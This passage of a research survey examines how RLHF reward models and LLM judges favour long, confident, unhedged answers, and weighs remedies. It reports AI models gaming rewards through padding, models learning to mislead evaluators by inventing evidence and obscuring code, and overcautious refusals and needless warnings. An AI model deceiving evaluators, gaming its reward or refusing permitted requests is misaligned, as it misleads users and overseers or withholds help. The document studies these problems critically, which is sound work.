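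Their measure, Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ), uses the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to replies, whatever it ends up saying. Each prompt $x_i$ in the training data comes with a real reply $y_i$, which the model should have learned to prefer to the stock reply $d$, "I don't know." RUQ is the share of the $N$ prompts on which it does:

$$\text{RUQ} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{|y_i|} > \frac{\log p(d \mid x_i)}{|d|}\right]$$

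The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Each extra token (a word or piece of a word) lowers a reply's total probability, so the formula divides by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing longer replies for their length.

Khayrallah and Sedoc trained chatbots on about 80,000 turns of practice conversation for learners of English. Their baseline preferred the real reply on only 28.5% of prompts, even though it had been trained on those replies. An existing remedy, filtering out utterances that go with many different prompts or replies, raised this to 37.9%. Tuning the ordinary training settings without filtering raised it to 95.3%.

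A model that ranks "I don't know" below the real reply can still generate dull replies, and human raters noticed much less of a change. On a five-point scale, tuning raised coherence from 3.5 to 3.8 and interestingness from 2.6 to 2.7, while human replies scored 4.6 and 4.0.

RUQ also requires a reply that is known to be better than the stock phrase, and sometimes there isn't one. Miehling and colleagues report that people rating Google's LaMDA model often marked it down for saying "I don't know" when asked for its favourite island, although it had no favourite. Training on such ratings removes honest uses of the phrase along with lazy ones.

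### How preference training lengthens answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the role of length at each stage of RLHF. The experiments used small Llama models, now long outdated, and three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

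| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model trained on their choices favoured them heavily. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most of the comparisons. The ones it predicted confidently were mostly those in which raters had preferred the longer answer, and its most confident mistakes came from favouring the longer answer when raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect and matches the raters' choice slightly more often than not, so a reward model can easily come to rely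 on it.

Reinforcement learning then raised rewards partly by making answers longer. To measure how much of the gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost the whole gain disappeared. More of it remained on Stack, partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

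They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $T$ a target:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{T} - 1\right|$$

Simulated raters preferred the WebGPT model trained with the length-only reward to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the win rates were 64% for the length-only reward and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The simulated raters may like length too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the length-only version from filling space with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.

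Some of the extra length is justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate a supported explanation above a vague one, and sometimes ask for more detail, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

Experts' choices are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons by clinicians and found that the preferred answers were longer. On a subset of 5,168 comparisons, a statistical model using length, clarity and completeness fitted the choices slightly better than one using accuracy and harmlessness (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.588 against 0.551). Elhassan and colleagues describe length, clarity and completeness as surface features, but completeness falls under the first maxim of quantity, so the clinicians may have had good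 reason to value it. More worryingly, about 50% of accuracy ratings for long answers were failing, against 24% for short answers, although harder cases may draw longer answers.

### Length bias in judges and padding in recent models

Language models that act as judges also favour longer answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised its score to 64.3% by telling it to give as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9% by telling it to be concise.

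Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with one term for the model $m$, one for length and one for the difficulty of the instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\sigma} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty. The other letters are fitted weights. The $\tanh$ makes very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

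With this correction, the score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same prompts. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by live users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A developer could still exploit the method by cutting off the answers a model did badly on, so that the regression would attribute the losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues constrained the length term slightly to discourage this.

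The bias still appears in more recent measurements. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made answers wordier and found that reward models and judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They tested five features in all, including jargon and vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. Length is hard to vary alone. In one of their sample rewrites, the longer answer about exercise adds that sessions should last at least 30 minutes a day, which some users would want to know.

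Reward models can also err the other way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models penalise correct answers for being wordy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured padding in 76 models available at the end of 2025. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply: unclear messages such as "help", questions with a one-word answer, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, which would become wrong or unclear if any word were removed. To score a model, they took the median number of characters it produced beyond that answer for each kind of prompt, then averaged the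 three medians.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score at 23 characters. GPT-4 scored 51 and GPT-5.2 scored 87. When asked for the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while several newer models added its diameter and other facts. Across the 57 models with known release dates, padding rose only weakly over time ($r = 0.21$), so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. GPT-5, one of the newer models, added a median of only 8.5 characters on the factual questions, the fewest of any model. The benchmark contains only prompts that need a short reply, so a model that kept every answer short, even when detail was needed, would do very well on it. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail as a control.

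### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how a small bias can distort length, and how a correction can overshoot. Suppose that an answer of $L$ tokens gives the user a fraction $1 - e^{-L/100}$ of the useful information, so that each token adds less than the one before. Reading costs 0.002 a token. The value to the user is

$$V(L) = 1 - e^{-L/100} - 0.002L$$

The best place to stop is where one more token is worth exactly what it costs. If the cost is $c$, that means $0.01e^{-L/100} = c$, which gives

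$$L^* = 100 \ln\frac{0.01}{c}$$

If the reward model then adds a bonus of 0.0015 per token, the net penalty falls to 0.0005 per token, and training lengthens the answer. A developer who notices the padding then adds a penalty of 0.0045 per token, which raises the net penalty to 0.005.

| What the answer maximises | Cost per token | Best length | Information given | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
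| The user's interests | 0.002 | 161 | 80% | 0.48 |
| A reward with a length bias | 0.0005 | 300 | 95% | 0.35 |
| The same reward with the penalty | 0.005 | 69 | 50% | 0.36 |

The last column always uses the true reading cost. By that measure, the curt answer is barely better than the padded one. A penalty of 0.0015 would have cancelled the bias exactly, but developers rarely know how large the bias is, and it may differ between kinds of questions.

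The best length also depends on the stakes. If the information is worth five times as much, as it might be in an answer about a medicine, the best length rises to about 322 tokens. A fixed target of 161 tokens, which suits the first question, would cut this answer in half.

### Remedies and how they fail

The simplest remedy for padding is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not rise at all on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters preferred them to the unpenalised ones only 44% of the time.

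A penalty that does shorten answers can also make a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model, with length penalties of different sizes. As the penalty grew, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The penalty caused these changes, since the same training without it left trivia accuracy and confidence where they had started. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a penalty stops training from changing length, training changes a related feature instead. Hedges are easy to cut because they take up words and reward models tend to favour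 confident answers.

An excessive length penalty can remove useful warnings in the same way. Suppose, in the units of the invented example, that a 20-token warning matters to one user in 50 and is worth 3 to that user, for an average value of 0.06. Having to read it reduces the answer's value by 0.04, so the answer should include it. The excessive penalty deducts 0.10 instead, so training removes the warning, which improves the answer for the 49 users in 50 who didn't need it. Nobody seems to have measured how often length penalties remove warnings.

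Some designs penalize answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a penalty that is zero while an answer's length stays within a band around the length of a real reply. Outside that band, the penalty grows steadily and is heavier for answers that are too short. This method requires a reference reply of the right length for every prompt, which developers of a general assistant seldom have. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a standard reward for outcomes alone made responses shrink to almost nothing. A reward that also credited reasoning steps made them grow without limit, but adding a length penalty to it kept their length stable.

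A hard cap on length is cruder and can hide the problem. *CoRe* (2026) reports that a model that rewrites search queries learned to add phrases covering several things the user might have meant, because the extra keywords raised its score. The scorer read only the part of the query within the cap, so padding beyond it did not lower the score. The researchers had to penalise both length and reaching the cap.

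The fix may belong in the training algorithm rather than the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, traces some growth in length to the way a training algorithm averages over tokens, which can give longer answers extra credit. It recommends averaging within each answer first. The symptom is a median length that keeps rising while correctness stays flat.

**Length-matched comparisons.** A developer can instead balance the data so that the longer answer is preferred in half of the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues tried this on three datasets, and the results differed. On Stack, the trained model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203), and simulated raters preferred its answers to those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD,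 the correlation between length and reward fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a deliberately padded answer lost. Disagreement between reward models and people fell by 3.4 points on length, compared with 22.8 on vagueness. They padded only answers that had already lost, so none of the added pairs shows a good answer losing because of padding alone.

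**Separating length from content.** Other methods estimate how much of a score comes from length and remove that part. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Over all prompts together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward is used to choose between answers to the same prompt, and a length bias remained there. When answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt were compared, all four of the strong reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured either shorter or longer ones. On school mathematics problems, all five models tested favoured longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published remedies for reward-model biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving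 it elsewhere.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the user's instruction from it, without using length directly. Off-topic padding makes the reconstruction worse, and answers did not grow longer during training. But restating the question at the start of an answer, which Borisov and colleagues list as a common kind of padding, should make the instruction easier to reconstruct.

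Letting users choose the length of answers removes the need to guess what they want, but models don't reliably follow the setting. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, with GPT-4 doing so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate and tended to appear when the model was uncertain. Users who ask for short answers also can't know which warnings have been left out, so developers should let the setting control explanation and examples but keep essential warnings at every length.

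### The deletion test

All these remedies use length as a proxy for padding. A judge can test for padding more directly by deleting a sentence and checking whether the user has lost anything they needed.

1. Before reading the answer, list what the user needs from the conversation, including any warning that applies.
2. Delete one sentence from the answer and check the list. Count a need as met if the user could easily infer it, except where a mistake would be dangerous.
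3. If nothing is lost, leave the sentence out and go on to the next. Otherwise put it back. Working in sequence matters, because two sentences that repeat each other both look unnecessary when tested separately.
4. Record the share of tokens deleted as padding.
5. Record separately any listed need that the full answer never met, since deletion can't reveal what was missing from the start.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold medicine. The answer reads: "Good question! Some cold medicines already contain ibuprofen, so check the label. If yours does, don't take any more. Colds usually clear up within a week or so." The first and last sentences can go. Most readers could infer the third from the second, but it should stay because an overdose is dangerous. If the user also takes a blood thinner, the answer fails the fifth step however short it is, because it omits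 the risk of bleeding.

Borisov and colleagues' ConCISE metric shortens an answer and checks that its meaning stays the same. It tests manner more than quantity, since it would keep the sentence about how long colds last.

The deletion test still relies on a judgement that models make poorly. GPT-5.2 agreed only weakly with Ginn and colleagues' annotators about which claims were unnecessary, so people should check a sample of the deletions. If the test were used as a reward, a model could also game it by spreading each point over several sentences so that none could be removed alone. It is safer to keep the test for evaluation, run it on the trained model's own answers, and check the accuracy and stated confidence of those answers.

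## Quality and manner: confident errors and missing hedges

Deleting "probably" from a sentence makes it shorter and more direct, so a judge grading manner will usually count the change as an improvement. But if the speaker isn't sure, the new sentence breaks Grice's second maxim of quality, which forbids claims without adequate evidence. A judge can check manner from the wording alone, but checking quality requires knowing whether the claim is true and what evidence the speaker has, and often the judge knows neither. A reward that combines the two maxims can therefore teach a model to drop honest hedges.

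Dropping a hedge also changes how users interpret an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People said they would rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening claimed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Grice's theory predicts this, because hearers presume that a cooperative speaker has adequate evidence and so treat an unqualified claim as a confident one.

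### What raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well human raters detect errors. They listed ten types of error, some inspired by Grice's maxims, including repetition (quantity) and factual errors (quality). One group of crowd workers marked the errors in 900 texts, mostly machine-written, and another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

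Raters also had trouble judging truth separately from other qualities. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. So asking people to score each maxim separately doesn't guarantee independent scores.

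In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the raters. They then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
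| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The 300 answers covered five styles, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% rests on only a few errors. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The gap between the two groups' labels is much better supported. In the assertive answers, crowd workers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A reward based on the crowd workers' labels would have penalized cautious answers as less accurate than assertive ones.

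More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a speaker who knows the subject has reason to sound sure.

### Training on what raters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effects of training that exploits these blind spots. They compared models before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers and had people judge whether each output was correct.

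In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, which is far too little time to read the passage. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on users' votes in Chatbot Arena.

The second task was programming. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. There was too little human data to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the evaluators. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. It counted as correct only if it passed all the available tests, an average of 34.

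| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved on either task. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't be due to the model failing different problems.

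The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. On the reading questions, the models cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent but false arguments. Their programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for and were harder to read. Breaking the maxim of manner in this way helped conceal a breach of quality, because evaluators struggle to check a program they can't follow. A manner criterion could therefore make errors in code easier to find, though in prose it may encourage a model to drop hedges.

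Such errors are also hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal state. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on these errors.

The models had only about seven billion parameters and are now old. A stronger model might have raised its reward by getting more answers right, but these may have had little room to improve except by becoming more persuasive. The evaluators were also in a hurry, but so are many people who supply training data, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward the errors they missed.

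### How reward models score a hedge

Zhou and colleagues traced missing hedges to training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF hedged more often than they claimed certainty, while models with it did the reverse.

The researchers then examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies expressing certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86.

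A reward gap of 5.89 means, by the usual formula for predicting choices from rewards, that people should prefer the plain reply to the hedged one about 99.7% of the time. The human choices used to train the reward model were much less one-sided. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and hedged texts were chosen 9% less often than plain ones in direct comparisons. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a mild dislike of hedging, much as the reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied exaggerated a slight preference for length. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the capital-city replies differed in little except phrasing, while the texts that people compared differed in many ways.

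Raters didn't favour emphatic certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm sure" were slightly more common in the rejected texts. Raters preferred plain statements, and the reward model scored them higher. Users still read these statements as confident.

These scores don't show that the reward model was wrong to mark hedges down. A speaker who knows the capital of France should simply name it. The problem arises when a reward model prefers a confident error to a hesitant truth, and Fein and colleagues tested for that. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of the replies. A reward model that can do the task should rank the four kinds of reply as follows:

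$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

In tests, five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, all preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer with one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such a reward would teach a model to hide its uncertainty.

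### Removing the bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. They apply it to the model's internal state $h$, the list of numbers from which the model computes the final score.

1. Give the reward model many pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, and record $h$ for each answer.
2. Subtract the average for the plain answers from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, that represents hedging.
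3. For every new answer, remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$, and compute the score from what is left:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the correction removes that part completely, and with a smaller value it removes only some of it.

The correction reduced the bias in all five reward models. Afterwards, each model still scored unhedged answers higher on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but it scored hedged answers higher on questions where that ranking had been wrong. So the models already contained some information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedges had masked. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

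A second test gave less consistent results. The researchers attached the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers, and checked whether the label that each reward model favoured matched how often it was right. In one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$. In another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, though $\alpha = 0.5$ left it unchanged. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the correlation was close to zero in most of the models. A developer would have to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is not yet known whether hedges would return in the right places.

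### A production rubric

A developer can introduce the same bias through a written rubric. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes the training of a trillion-parameter model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For open-ended requests, whose answers no program can check, the model judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs against a rubric. The resulting rankings supplied the reward.

The rubric's first core criterion, "Clarity and Relevance", favours an answer that is succinct but fully addresses what the user wants, without unnecessary detail or straying from the question. When the user expects a choice, it also favours a single, well-defined answer. In Grice's terms, this criterion covers relation, manner and both maxims of quantity. The other two core criteria concern natural conversation and a neutral tone. The last, called "Objective and Grounded Interaction", covers flattery and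 remarks about the conversation, but not evidence.

The team dealt with truth mainly outside these criteria. A separate judge checked for sentences that made factual claims unsupported by the context, a test close to Grice's second maxim of quality. The team also kept training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its more subjective judgements would improve too.

Two further rules were meant to stop the model from exploiting the rubric. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. The team warns that the framework may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is ambiguous, so that the model sometimes overstates its certainty. They attribute this to the demand for direct, decisive answers, as in the first criterion, and to the ban on disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".

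But neither of the two published rules forbids hedging. Perhaps the team used an unpublished rule, or perhaps it treated a disclaimer as a comment on the answer's own quality, which is roughly what the second rule covers. Anyone who copies the published rubric would reproduce the first cause of overstated certainty but not necessarily the second cause. The warning is also only a prediction about side effects, with no measurement of how often they occur.

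### Does RLHF work against every maxim?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) claims more broadly that RLHF rewards politeness and fluency at the expense of truth, and so distorts all four of Grice's maxims. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to track the truth to hide it, but on DeVilling's account an RLHF-trained model is more like Frankfurt's bullshitter, because its reward depends on the impression it makes.

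The paper is conceptual and presents no new measurements, but other studies bear on each link.

| Maxim | What RLHF rewards, and the harm, according to DeVilling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Long answers, which assert more than the model can justify | Good for length. Less clear for the harm: when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, stated confidence rose |
| Quality | Fluency over grounding | Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness barely changed |
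| Manner | Fluent prose that conceals uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues and Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedges |
| Relation | Answers that please the user over answers that are correct | Reward models sometimes favour agreement with a user's mistake |

The link for manner has the most direct support, because the reward fell when researchers changed only the hedge. The link for quantity is the most doubtful, because shortening answers should have reduced overconfidence if long answers caused it, but it did not.

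The evidence suggests that RLHF rewards truth a little and sounding confident somewhat more. DeVilling's claim that truth "carries no gradient" in such training, meaning that becoming more truthful does not increase a model's reward, is too strong. Factual errors slightly lowered the overall scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, and direct answers in Liu and colleagues' mushroom task were more truthful after RLHF. Preferences are also no longer the only signal, since Kimi K2's training included rewards for verified answers and a judge for unsupported claims.

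A 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues also counts against DeVilling. After RLHF, models' internal probabilities for their answers became less well calibrated, but the confidence figures they stated when asked became better calibrated. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models express doubt, cites this finding.

DeVilling has a partial answer to this. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 70% confidence, and 35 are right. Its calibration is perfect, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", users will trust all 50 and be misled by 15. A model can therefore give accurate confidence figures on request and still leave out the hedges that users need. This would reconcile Tian and colleagues' result with the missing hedges that Zhou and colleagues found.

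DeVilling proposes dividing how confident an answer sounds by how much evidence supports it. A ratio near 1 would be ideal, and a much larger one would indicate overclaiming. DeVilling acknowledges that there is no reliable way to measure the evidence behind a claim, so the ratio can't be used as a reward yet.

### Making it pay to say "I don't know"

Many tests count only right answers, so a confident error scores the same as an admission of ignorance. Kimi K2, for example, scored 31.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but the score doesn't show whether it bluffed on the rest or declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts, and recorded hedges and refusals as well as errors. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined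 to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most tests give an admission of ignorance the same score as an error. They recommend deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

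$$q - 3(1 - q) = 4q - 3$$

This is above zero only if $q$ is above 75%. For any penalty $k$, the threshold is $k/(1+k)$, so a developer who wants a threshold $t$ should set $k = t/(1-t)$. The table gives the expected score for answering.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | 50% sure | 75% sure | 90% sure | Worth answering above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 50% |
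| 3 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 9 | −4.00 | −1.50 | 0 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model always does better by guessing than by not answering. The developer can match the penalty to the stakes, making it small for trivia and large for drug doses.

The scheme relies on the judge knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose the model has probability $q$ of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of wrong ones. The model then earns the point with probability $q + f(1-q)$, and with a nominal penalty of 3, it gains on average by answering when that probability exceeds 75%. In Wen and colleagues' first experiment, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. At the first rate, the model gains by answering once it is about 58% sure. At the second, the threshold falls to about 28%, so the scheme would reward answers that are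 much more likely to be wrong than right.

Those rates come from hard questions and hurried evaluators, so they only illustrate the problem. In principle, the developer could restore the 75% threshold with a larger penalty, about 10.5 at the 65.1% rate. But training may make the model better at convincing the judge, and then even that penalty would be too small. It is safer to apply the scheme only to questions whose answers the judge can look up.

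### Rewarding stated confidence

Choosing between answering and abstaining is crude, because a model that is 60% sure may still have something useful to say. A developer can ask it to state a confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, and reward it for being accurate about that as well. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a suitable reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a forecast. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

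$$q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2$$

If a model has probability $q$ of being right and states confidence $c$, the slope of its expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q - c)$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states exactly $q$. A model that is 70% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

If the developer subtracts the plain distance between $c$ and $y$ instead of its square, the model loses the incentive to state its confidence accurately. The same model then earns 0.28 on average for stating 70% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Under that rule, the model does best by claiming certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

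Without the first term, $y$, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When the term is included, that response scores zero and an honest answer scores $q^2$ on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being correct.

Ulmer and colleagues describe several reinforcement learning methods of this kind. Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded agreement between confidence and correctness, and Tao and colleagues (2024) rewarded agreement between confidence and the quality of the response. Leng and colleagues (2025), who had found that reward models favour confident answers, also retrained the reward model. The listener-based methods of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues and Band and colleagues pursue the same goal by judging a response by what it leads a reader to believe. Only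 a few of the 53 publications that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed used reinforcement learning, while 78% simply prompted a model to express its confidence.

Most of the methods use numbers, but people usually express doubt in words, which are vague. In studies, interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the word to mean a higher chance when the stakes are higher, such as when a doctor applies it to deafness rather than insomnia. If the reward converts each phrase to a number, an error in the conversion becomes an error in the reward. One way to avoid this is to train on numbers and then have the model express each range with a fixed phrase, such as "probably" for 60% to 85%. Users could learn what each phrase means if the model always used it the same way.

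### When everything is hedged

Rewarding every hedge to correct for missing ones would repeat the mistake of a length penalty. The model could then attach "I may be wrong" to every answer, and users could no longer tell which answers to check.

Caution can also replace the answer. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to be uncertain and defensive, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Even without that instruction, an RLHF-trained Llama 2 model, when asked for a sloe gin recipe, warned that making it might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients, and suggested looking for safe alternatives.

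Current models have a subtler version of the problem. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 by human experts and non-experts. It separated genuine markers of doubt, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds doubtful but doesn't specify what is uncertain. The models used genuine markers at a rate between those of the two human groups. They used performed hesitancy about twice as often as the humans did, at 0.114 markers per sentence against 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts. The models also ended 24.0% of their essays without a resolution, compared with 2.7% for experts.

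The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. Their prompts included the instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have prompted some of the empty phrases, although Bakhshi thinks it more likely suppressed them. Bakhshi also used automatic annotation, probably by a language model, and did not formally check its reliability against human coders. Still, the distinction is useful for a rubric, because "the trial included only 40 patients" gives the reader a reason for doubt, while "this is a complex issue" doesn't tell them what to doubt.

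A model's hedges can also depend on the social setting instead of the evidence. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles. When a model played someone far below the questioner in rank, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty. In a neutral setting, most models expressed it less fully. Since the questions were the same, the extra hedges probably signalled deference, as hedges often do between people.

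Needless hedges seem to do less lasting damage than missing ones. Zhou and colleagues had people play a 50-round trivia game with an AI helper. Players lost a point for trusting a wrong answer and nothing for looking the answer up. In one version, the helper was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in the rounds with misleading confidence, and only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the helper's confidence was reliable. In another version, the helper hedged five right answers instead. Players made the right choice 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% of the time in the later ones. Each version had only about 25 players, and all the questions were about capital cities.

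The rubric can avoid both failures by assessing hedges only under quality. A justified "probably" carries information, so the judge should not count it as clutter under manner. Under quality, the judge should check whether the expressed confidence fits the evidence, and penalise needless hedges as well as missing ones.

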